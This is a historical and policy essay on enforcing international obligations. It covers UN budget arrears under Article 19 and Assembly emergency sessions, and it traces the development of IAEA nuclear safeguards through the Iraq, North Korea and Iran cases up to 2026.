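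American diplomats could probably have forced a decision by objecting to one of the agreed items, but they were no longer sure of winning. On 16 August 1965 the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, told a UN committee that his country still thought Article 19 applied but recognised that the Assembly would not enforce it. He added that if other members could make exceptions to the duty to pay, the United States reserved the right to do the same for "strong and compelling reasons". Members then agreed not to apply the article to the debts for UNEF and ONUC, and to ask for voluntary contributions to cover them.

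Article 19 was an automatic penalty, like the sanctions in the League's Covenant, but members again made it a political choice when the offender was a powerful state. It has worked better against weaker states. Iran, for example, lost its vote in January 2022 and recovered it within weeks, after South Korea used about $18 million of frozen Iranian money to pay part of what Iran owed.

The dispute also changed how the UN created forces. The Assembly has not set up another armed force, apart from a small one in West New Guinea in 1962. The Council has authorised the later operations, so each permanent member can veto a mission before having to pay for it. The Assembly still divides the cost, and the permanent members pay a higher share of it than they do of the regular budget.

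The United States used the option Goldberg had reserved. From the 1980s onward, Congress withheld part of the country's dues to press for budget cuts and other reforms, and in 1994 it limited American payments to 25 per cent of peacekeeping costs. The UN usually charged more, so the difference accumulated as debt. In 1999 the United States came close to losing its vote in the General Assembly, and Congress released enough money to keep it.

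### Emergency sessions since 2022

The Assembly had not opened a new emergency session for 25 years when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council, and the Council then called an emergency session of the Assembly despite Russia's vote against it. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to five, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw completely. Later resolutions called for a register of the damage and for ways to hold those responsible to account.

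*Power Shift*, a law article, argues that this revival moved power from the Council to the Assembly. That is true of naming an aggressor, which the Council could not do over a Russian veto. But the Assembly did not recommend armed force, and Russian troops stayed in Ukraine. Governments imposed sanctions on Russia under their own laws, and many had started before the Assembly voted.

Support has also weakened. UNN's *UN General Assembly resumes emergency session on Russian aggression against Ukraine* (2026) reports that the session resumed in February 2026 at the request of Ukraine and Latvia. The People's Daily's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Ukraine calling for immediate ceasefire* (2026) reports that the Assembly called for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire by 107 votes to 12, with 51 abstentions. The United States abstained. The vote totals from 2022 and 2026 are only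 roughly comparable because the texts made different demands. Still, losing American support matters a good deal because the Assembly relies on its members to act.

The Assembly has gone further over Gaza and the West Bank, in an emergency session that began in 1997 and has resumed many times. In September 2024 it recommended sanctions to make Israel comply with an opinion of the International Court, and limits on trade in products from Israeli settlements, according to *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 79th Session* (Gaston, Hinkhouse and Nickel, 2025). In 1982 the Assembly had already asked members to cut diplomatic and trade relations with Israel, but many did not.

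Gaston and her co-authors also examined 45 conflicts and crises. In 33 of them, the Assembly adopted a resolution only after the Council had acted or been blocked by a veto or the threat of one. The Assembly did not use the procedure over the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, and it dealt with the Syrian civil war in ordinary sessions despite repeated vetoes.

The Assembly can also set up peace operations without the Council (Gaston, 2026, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*), but somebody has to pay for them.

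### The cash shortage of 2025–2026

The UN entered 2025 with a deficit of $135 million. *UN Chief Slashes 2026 Budget, Warns Organization Faces ‘Race to Bankruptcy’* (Voice of Vienna, 2025) reports that by late September it had collected 66 per cent of that year's contributions, down from 78 per cent a year earlier. In October the UN announced that it would cut about a quarter of its peacekeeping troops and police for lack of money.

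The UN's financial rules made the shortage worse. When members pay late, the UN has to spend less than its budget allows. It must then return the unspent amount to members as credits against future dues, even though some of that money never arrived. Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the UN might have to return $600 million in 2027 and asked the Assembly to suspend such credits during a cash crisis.

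Members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The approved budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports more recent figures that an Indian delegate gave the Assembly's budget committee in October 2026.

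| | A year earlier | Autumn 2026 | Who owed most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $1.87 billion | $1.46 billion | One member, over 90 per cent |
| Peacekeeping | $3.7 billion | $4.1 billion | Two members, about 88 per cent |

The delegate did not name the debtors, but the largest is clearly the United States. In September 2026 it paid $725 million to the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, but it still owed more than $4 billion in total. By the end of that month, 141 of the 193 members had paid their regular dues in full, so the crisis does not come from a general refusal to pay.

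The Soviet Union owed the UN money in the 1960s, and Russia now criticises the United States for the same thing. In November 2026 Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, complained that American debt was affecting the UN's work, according to *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Russia had itself been behind on its payments a year earlier.

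The United States may again be close to the limit in Article 19. Its share of the regular budget is 22 per cent, or about $760 million a year. Its share of peacekeeping is 27 per cent, or roughly $1.5 billion a year if costs stay near the $5.4 billion the Assembly approved for the year to June 2026. Two years of dues would then be about $4.4 billion. This is a rough estimate, since both budgets and payments change during the year. But the American government could keep its vote by paying just enough to stay below the limit, which would still leave the UN several billion dollars short.

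## How the IAEA's inspection rights were narrowed, 1953–1972

In December 1953 President Eisenhower, who as a general had doubted Baruch's sanctions, proposed a much smaller scheme than the atomic authority proposed in 1946. Under his plan, known as Atoms for Peace, governments would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would store and guard it and distribute it for peaceful uses. The nuclear powers would keep their bombs, and other countries would get help with reactors.

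The Soviet Union objected at first that more reactors would mean more material for bombs. This was correct, since a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. The US government thought the risk was small, partly because it would keep its own arsenal. Washington lost interest in a central store once Moscow refused to take part, because only Western countries would have contributed to it, according to Ozga's doctoral thesis, *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (2001), which draws on the records of the IAEA's Board. The agency that governments eventually founded could arrange supplies and check how states used them, but it never held enough fuel to put much pressure on a state that cheated.

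### What the Statute allowed

Twelve governments, by then including the Soviet Union, drafted the IAEA's Statute in early 1956, and a conference of 81 states completed it that October. Article XII.A gives inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. The agency may also examine plant designs, require records and make a state deposit plutonium it does not need for peaceful work.

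Article XII.C requires the Board to report a breach and to call on the state to remedy it. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials back only if the state does not comply within a reasonable time.

These powers apply only where a state has accepted safeguards, which it can do by taking help from the agency, asking the agency to check a deal with another country, or volunteering some of its own plants. A state could therefore join the IAEA, sit on its Board and vote on other countries' inspections without ever admitting an inspector.

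Britain and the United States had considered giving the agency control over every nuclear project in every country without the bomb, but dropped the idea because they expected other governments to reject such unequal treatment. At the conference, India, supported by Ceylon, Egypt and Indonesia, raised the same objection to the weaker draft, arguing that inspectors would visit only the countries that needed help, while advanced countries built whatever they liked. India secured wording that limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", and states won the right to keep plutonium for their own reactors and research. A Polish amendment to make the Statute's obligations subject to each state's sovereign rights failed.

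Countries that disliked these terms could also buy elsewhere. In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor. Canada asked for safeguards on the fuel, but India replied that its word was enough and hinted that it might turn to the Soviet Union, so Canada eased its demands. India later used plutonium from this reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. The IAEA (1983) points out that the device contained no material under its safeguards.

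The Statute left the details of inspection to later documents. Most of them have names beginning with INFCIRC, short for "information circular".

| Document | What it covered | Routine access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 (1961) | Reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat | A limited number of visits a year |
| INFCIRC/66 (1965, extended in 1966 and 1968) | Reactors of any size, then plants that reprocess, convert or fabricate fuel | At any time in larger plants, a limited number of visits in smaller ones |
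| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | All nuclear material in peaceful use in member states without nuclear weapons | Left to agreements with the IAEA |
| INFCIRC/153 (1971) | The same material | Agreed "strategic points" in declared plants |

Coverage grew at every stage. Inspectors also gained freedom of access inside the larger plants during the 1960s, but they lost much of it in 1971.

### The first rules, 1959–1964

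The Board first had to apply Article XII in January 1959, after Japan asked the agency for three tonnes of uranium. The staff proposed to review the reactor's design, receive regular reports and make inspections, and to settle the details later. The Board refused to approve this because it wanted the limits in writing first. South Africa doubted that three tonnes justified any safeguards, and India suggested asking Japan for a simple promise. Neither country prevailed, but the staff learned from the argument how little freedom the Board would give them.

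The Board adopted INFCIRC/26, the first general set of rules, on 31 January 1961. It capped routine inspections at six a year, even for the largest plants it covered. Inspectors could make special inspections only if a state reported an unusual incident or something unforeseen happened. The rules covered the plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor, but if a state used that plutonium as fuel in a second reactor, they did not cover the new plutonium made there. They also left out reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel and so bring a state much closer to a bomb than a reactor alone does.

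India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) led the opposition, with support from the Soviet bloc. India and four other Asian countries proposed replacing the system with a voluntary one run by the states themselves. They complained of "atomic colonialism" because the nuclear powers would accept no comparable inspection. The United States had weakened its case in 1959 by making concessions on safeguards to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, so that it could sell reactors in Europe.

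India also argued that help with peaceful reactors could teach a country skills it needed for weapons, so controls made little sense unless they also covered military programmes. This argument supported extending inspections to the great powers rather than having no inspections at all.

The Soviet Union changed its mind within a few years. It had helped China's nuclear programme and then quarrelled with China, and it was worried about nuclear development in West Germany and Japan. In February 1964 the Board extended the rules to larger reactors and to every later generation of plutonium, and allowed inspectors access to those reactors at all times. Inspections had begun in 1962 with a visit to a research reactor in Norway.

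### INFCIRC/66 and the fear of spying

The Board replaced these rules in 1965 with INFCIRC/66. The full version, *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (IAEA, 1968), ties the number of inspections to the "effective kilograms" of material in a plant. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, because slightly enriched uranium is less useful for bombs.

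For example, 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent counts as four effective kilograms (100 × 0.2²). A reactor with no more than that could receive one routine inspection a year, while one that held 58 kg of plutonium, or made that much in a year, could receive twelve. Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors could come at any time without warning the state.

Several governments wanted to limit surprise visits. The United Arab Republic wanted notice for administrative reasons, and India wanted to allow surprise visits only if the state's own agreement provided for them. Japan argued that two announced visits and one unannounced visit a year would normally be enough. The Board accepted a Dutch compromise that kept the right to surprise visits but left the procedures to each agreement, so a government could still negotiate how much warning it would get.

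Brazil, India, Japan and the Netherlands also pressed for protection of their industries. Under INFCIRC/66, the agency must avoid hampering a state's economic development and take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets. It cannot ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless the Board explicitly decides that it should. It may not tell other governments what its inspectors learn, and it may give the Board only the details that the work requires. These rules made it easier for states to accept inspectors, but a worried neighbouring state had to trust the agency's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

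Special inspections became slightly easier, because the agency could now make one if any report from the state suggested a need, and it only had to tell the Board afterwards. But INFCIRC/66 still applied only to particular materials and plants, so a state could run an inspected reactor alongside another that it had built itself and never disclosed.

### What West Germany, Japan and Euratom wanted from the treaty

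The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, closed this gap for the states that joined. It required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Members can still leave on three months' notice if they claim that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests.

The treaty also allowed unequal treatment to continue at least until the nuclear powers disarmed. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons and did not have to accept inspection. Other governments proposed safeguards on the nuclear powers' civilian plants, and some wanted them on military ones too. The United States and Britain voluntarily promised to open their civilian plants to inspection, except where national security was involved, but the Soviet Union refused. India objected that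 a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith committed the nuclear powers to nothing definite, and it never joined the treaty.

West German and Japanese companies hoped to sell reactors and fuel abroad, and they complained that inspectors from competing countries might learn their methods while their American, British and Soviet rivals avoided such visits. Japan wanted safeguards that were "simplified and mechanised as much as possible". West Germany proposed in 1967 that inspectors use instruments at a few points in each plant to follow the flow of nuclear material, rather than inspect the whole plant.

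American and Canadian delegates warned that this would restrict what inspectors could see, particularly in complicated plants, but they could not easily refuse. The Soviet Union supported the treaty largely to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and Ozga reports that West German officials convinced the Soviets that West Germany would join only on these terms. This gave the countries whose membership mattered most the most influence over how thoroughly the agency would inspect them.

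Euratom's members thought IAEA inspections were unnecessary because Euratom's own inspectors already checked civilian plants in Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. They considered their system more accurate than the IAEA's, and it covered civilian plants in France, which the NPT would have exempted from inspection. They also feared that the agency's inspectors would include spies from the Soviet bloc.

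A 1965 American draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would have accepted "equivalent" safeguards in place of the IAEA's. The Soviet Union objected that this amounted to self-inspection. The charge was a little unfair, because Euratom's inspectors worked for the European community and not for the government whose plants they visited, but all of Euratom's members were Western countries, and Moscow had no reason to rely on their assurances about West Germany. The final treaty lets states negotiate with the IAEA as a group. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA agreed to verify their findings. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons joined the NPT in 1975. Japan joined in 1976, under a safeguards agreement similar to Euratom's in many respects.

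### Strategic points and special inspections

A committee of the Board worked out the new safeguards between June 1970 and March 1971. The Board approved the result, INFCIRC/153, in April 1971, and the first agreement based on it, with Finland, entered into force in February 1972.

Under INFCIRC/153 the state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the agency verifies them. Routine inspections normally take place only at strategic points, which the agency and the state choose when they review the plant's design. In a fuel factory, these might be the door where uranium arrives, the store, and the door where finished fuel leaves. If inspectors can measure everything that passes these points, they should be able to tell whether material is missing without watching the machines in between. This protects commercial secrets, but inspectors may therefore miss suspicious equipment in the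 next room. Jiri Beranek, a Czech member of the agency's safeguards advisory group, told Ozga that the method even made safeguards more expensive and complicated.

The agency must usually give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, or a week at less sensitive plants, although it can make some visits without warning. Other limits reduced what it would know:

- Uranium producers, led by South Africa, kept full safeguards from starting until uranium was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.
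- A state did not have to report a new plant while the plant contained no nuclear material.
- States could withdraw material from safeguards to power submarines and other naval vessels.

The committee rejected some proposals as going too far, including Japan's attempts to abolish surprise visits and to make the agency rely on instruments that the inspected state had installed. The agency also kept its right to examine plant designs, though it could no longer use all the powers the Statute allowed.

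The committee also kept special inspections. The agency can request one if it considers the information from a state, including the results of routine inspections, inadequate to do its job. Such an inspection can go beyond the strategic points, but the agency needs the state's agreement to visit additional places. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is urgent and call on it to comply. A state that still refuses can keep the inspectors out, but it faces a report to the Security Council.

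Whether the agency could use this power to look for hidden plants depended on what counted as grounds for suspicion. Australia objected to letting it follow up information from every source, because a hostile government could invent stories about its neighbour, and the committee rejected the idea. Italy's governor said he could not imagine the agency dealing with material that a state had not declared. American representatives told an IAEA official that the agency did not need to search for secret activities, since the United States would supply information when necessary. The agency would then have depended on what one powerful member chose to reveal.

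INFCIRC/153 was broader than these remarks. It gives the agency the right and duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and does not limit this to material the state has declared. The Board can also act without proof of a weapons programme if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing. Governments narrowed the system in 1971 partly through the text and partly by making clear to the agency's staff that they did not want them to use all the powers it gave them.

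### How inspectors account for plutonium

INFCIRC/153 defines the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it doesn't define a significant quantity. In 1977 an advisory group proposed 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and the agency adopted these figures as guidelines. Each is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

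Inspectors look for a loss of this size by drawing up a balance, much as a shopkeeper checks stock. A small plant might reprocess 80 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year, about 1 per cent of it plutonium.

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| In the plant at the start of the year | 20 |
| Received in used fuel | + 800 |
| Shipped out | − 790 |
| Expected at the end of the year | 30 |
| Measured at the end of the year | 26 |
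| Unaccounted for | 4 |

The missing 4 kg might have been diverted to make a bomb, but it might also be stuck in pipes or result from measurement errors. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) puts the difference in such plants at usually between 0.5 and 1 per cent of what passes through. That would be 4 to 8 kg a year in this example, or up to one significant quantity, and 40 to 80 kg in a plant ten times as large. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, concludes that a government running such a plant could remove enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without detection. Cameras and seals can make this harder, but the accounts alone could not prove that plutonium had been removed.

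Inspectors might also discover a theft only after the state had made its bomb. The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but it estimates that a well-prepared state could turn either metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. Once the inspectors discovered the theft, the Board and the Security Council would still have to meet.

Cochran's group also argued that the significant quantities should be about eight times smaller. Cochran's own estimates support this only for a small bomb built by a highly skilled designer. For a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, he estimates that a state with little skill would need 6 kg of plutonium, fairly close to the official figure. A state making its first bomb would probably be closer to this low-skill case.

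### The case for accepting the limits

Most governments that accepted these compromises knew they were weakening the system. They thought imperfect inspection was better than none, and the failure of the Baruch Plan had shown that they could end up with none. Mason Willrich, an American safeguards expert whom Ozga quotes, wrote in 1968 that a treaty allowing inspectors into every suspected weapons site would probably be too intrusive for many countries to accept.

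The membership figures support this argument. According to the IAEA booklet, 118 states without recognised nuclear weapons had joined the NPT by the end of 1982, and 39 of them had significant nuclear activities. Only eleven such states that had joined neither the NPT nor a similar Latin American treaty were running or building nuclear plants, and in seven of those, safeguards covered all the substantial activities the agency knew about. In the early 1950s, no international inspector had yet checked a nuclear plant anywhere.

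The other four states, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, all built nuclear weapons, although Israel has never admitted it and South Africa later dismantled its own. Inspections therefore did not cover the countries where they were most needed. Stricter rules would not have helped, since these countries had refused even the weaker ones.

It is harder to judge whether West Germany and Japan would have stayed out of a stricter system. They said they needed the limits, but governments often overstate their conditions in negotiations, and both depended on American protection. The United States might have obtained somewhat more access by pressing them harder. This would have been easier if the nuclear powers had accepted the same inspections, because that would have removed the main complaint about unfair competition.

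High membership is also weak evidence that inspectors could catch a member that cheated. The agency checked what states declared, and most governments were content with that until the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

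## Nuclear inspection after Iraq, North Korea and Iran, 1991–2026

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and the inspectors found none of its reactor fuel missing. Elsewhere on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Other governments discovered how large the programme was only in 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

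### Why inspectors missed Iraq's programme

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written mainly by specialists at American government laboratories, puts most of the blame on the safeguards rules. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those inspectors visited, but the 1971 model agreement (INFCIRC/153) gave them no routine right to look there.

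Iraq could also finish an enrichment plant in secret without breaking its agreement, because the agency's standard terms required states to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. States had to report shipments of nuclear material but not of equipment, and Iraq imported much of the specialised equipment for its secret work.

The agency could have requested a special inspection, but according to Rosenthal and colleagues, people came to see such requests as confrontational and thought the director general needed a compelling case to make one. He was unlikely to have one against Iraq, since the agency knew little about the country beyond what Iraq told it. Western intelligence services had also missed much of the programme, so a wider right of access might not have helped unless someone had told the inspectors where to go.

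The inspectors did better with material that Iraq had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under inspection and use it to make a bomb, but the war stopped the work at an early stage. Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no significant diversion of declared material under any NPT safeguards agreement up to 2010.

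### Inspectors with the right to go anywhere

In April 1991 the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire with Iraq. Under Resolution 687, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA, which formed a special Action Team. Inspectors from both bodies could go anywhere without warning, interview people, remove documents and fly over the country.

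The Council also reversed the usual effect of the veto. It had banned trade with Iraq in August 1990, and under Resolution 687 the ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The United States or Britain could therefore veto an end to the ban, and members friendly to Iraq could not use their own vetoes to lift it.

Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. In September they held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not return documents about the bomb programme. By early 1994 the IAEA had nevertheless removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material it knew of and destroyed the main plants. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. It also found that Iraq had imported tens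 of tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons.

Support for the inspections weakened as the embargo continued. Iraqi civilians suffered badly under it. France and Russia, which hoped for oil contracts and repayment of old debts, wanted to ease the sanctions. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, which gave Iraq much less reason to meet them. In October, China, France and Russia abstained on a resolution that threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban, and within weeks Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors.

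Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts, which helped it start quickly but made it look less independent. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to listen to Iraqi military communications, so the accusation was at least partly true.

Iraq stopped cooperating during 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing, which the Council had not specifically authorised. UNSCOM never returned, but a successor body began inspections in November 2002. It found no large stocks of banned weapons, but the United States invaded the following March. American search teams then concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and no longer had significant chemical stocks. The inspectors of the 1990s had succeeded far better than their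 critics believed, but they could not prove that Iraq had no banned weapons left.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the agency begin full inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Samples from the plant suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have more than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that probably held nuclear waste. Testing that waste could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

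In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military facilities. The Board looked at the American images and supported Blix, accepting that the agency could use intelligence from its members. Rosenthal and colleagues consider this an important precedent. Australia had warned against using such intelligence in 1971.

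North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, so Resolution 825, passed in May, only called on North Korea to reconsider and to admit the inspectors. Thirteen Council members voted for it, and China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June after talks with the United States, but kept the two sites closed.

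In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past plutonium production. The IAEA's Board responded with one of the few penalties it could impose itself, cutting off all but medical assistance, and North Korea left the agency three days later. North Korea also threatened to treat UN sanctions as an act of war, as Mussolini had done over oil sanctions in 1935. The US government considered bombing the reactor site but feared a war that could have killed hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea. In October the United States agreed to arrange fuel oil and two new reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium plants. The deal postponed the special inspection for years.

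The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003, and the Board again reported it to the Council. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months of their first visit, so poor detection does not explain this failure.

### What the Additional Protocol added

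The Board changed some rules without a new treaty. In 1992 it asked states to report a nuclear plant when they decided to build it, which closed the 180-day gap for those that agreed. In 1995 it accepted environmental sampling at any place inspectors could already enter. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may remain even after a thorough cleaning.

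Other changes needed each state's consent. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to safeguards agreements, in May 1997 after less than a year of formal negotiation.

| Subject | What the protocol added | What states left out or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | Access to every building, usually at a day's notice or less | States may hide commercial or sensitive details |
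| Other places | Access to resolve questions about a state's nuclear work | If a state cannot open a place for sampling, it may offer another nearby |
| Information | Reports on mines, waste, future plans and research without nuclear material | The equipment lists omit items for building the bomb itself |
| Equipment | Reports on the manufacture and export of specialised nuclear items | No routine reports on imports, no systematic checks on trade, and no dual-use items |

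Dual-use items, such as precision machine tools, have both industrial and nuclear uses. The agency's staff had wanted states to report both exports and imports of nuclear equipment so that it could compare them. Dropping import reports probably mattered less than it seems, because a government buying centrifuges in secret was unlikely to declare them. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and neither the network nor its customers would have reported the sales.

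Rosenthal and colleagues credit the agreement partly to American leadership and to concessions that reduced the cost to industry. The nuclear powers also helped by accepting some of the measures themselves, although China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Iraq had little influence on the talks because it had just lost a war.

The protocol remains voluntary. Rosenthal and colleagues count 85 states without nuclear weapons that had adopted it by March 2009, and by 2025 it was in force in more than 140 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had still not signed. Iran applied it without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006, when the Board reported the country to the Security Council, and again from 2016 to 2021. Iran could therefore withdraw the extra access when its relations with other governments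 worsened, which was when inspectors most needed it.

### How snapback worked

An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Council the next year. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for them.

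In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but expected that Russia or China might veto new ones. The Council solved this problem in Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously, with a procedure known as snapback:

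1. A government that is party to the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. The Council has 30 days to decide whether to continue the relief from sanctions. If no member proposes a resolution to do so within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto, like any other.
4. If none passes in time, the old sanctions return.

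The penalty was nearly automatic because it needed one government's complaint but no new decision by the Council, so a veto could help only the accuser.

The permanent members had given up little. They had already voted for these sanctions, the target was a single state without a permanent seat, and the procedure would expire after ten years. The United States wouldn't have accepted such a rule for penalties against itself or an ally, and presumably neither would Russia or China.

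The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States had left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it claimed it was still a "participant" under the resolution and could start the procedure. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, its president took no action, and hardly any government applied the sanctions that the United States declared restored.

### The second attempt, in 2025

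Britain, France and Germany could use snapback only until it expired on 18 October 2025. They offered to extend that deadline if Iran let inspectors back to its main nuclear sites, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They were not satisfied with Iran's response and notified the Council on 28 August.

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it, nine members opposed it and two abstained, according to Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine required, so the Western powers did not need their vetoes. If the nine opponents had proposed new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed the proposal.

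A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also received only four votes. The old sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, as Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) explains.

Russia and China claim that the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was illegal. In a Security Council debate in March 2026, Russia argued that the European governments had lost the right to use snapback by violating the nuclear deal themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. France denied violating the deal. Russia and China also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it.

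The argument about expiry depends on the argument about violations, because the resolution would have ended the old sanctions in October only if snapback had not already restored them. On violations, the text favours the Europeans, because any participant can make a complaint without the Council's approval. There is some legal support for the idea that a government cannot claim rights under a deal it has broken, but that idea applies better to the American attempt of 2020. No court has ruled on the dispute.

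Although Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, they could obstruct the bodies that supervise them. Massoud reports that the Council's sanctions committee on Iran still had no chair in September 2026 and could not work. The two countries also rejected all eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel of experts, then vetoed the panel's renewal, so no UN body investigates violations. Britain accuses Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones, which suggests that an arms embargo may achieve little if one of the target's major trading partners says the embargo does not exist.

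Western governments could set up their own monitoring team, as they and several allies did for North Korea after Russia ended the UN panel monitoring sanctions there in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot make Russian or Chinese officials search a ship.

### Iran after the attacks

On 12 June 2025, before the Europeans used snapback, the Board had voted 19 to three, with eleven abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. The finding concerned unexplained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. It did not cover the enriched uranium that most worried Western governments, because Iran had declared that material and inspectors were still measuring it.

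On the same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The Security Council had not authorised them, and the Arms Control Association calls them illegal.

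The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, and ended inspection of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that just before the bombing Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency uses as its guideline for one bomb. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the enriched uranium remains at one site but cannot check this.

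The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, when the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium. These dates come from the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the agency's latest report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear sites.

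Iran's ambassador to the agency says the attacks have made safe access to the damaged plants "materially impossible". Western governments answer that the director general, Rafael Grossi, sees no technical obstacle. Iran also has a security reason to keep inspectors away, because if they located the surviving uranium, their reports could help an enemy choose its next targets. Two rounds of bombing have made this fear harder to dismiss, although Iran is still legally required to accept safeguards. Its president said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

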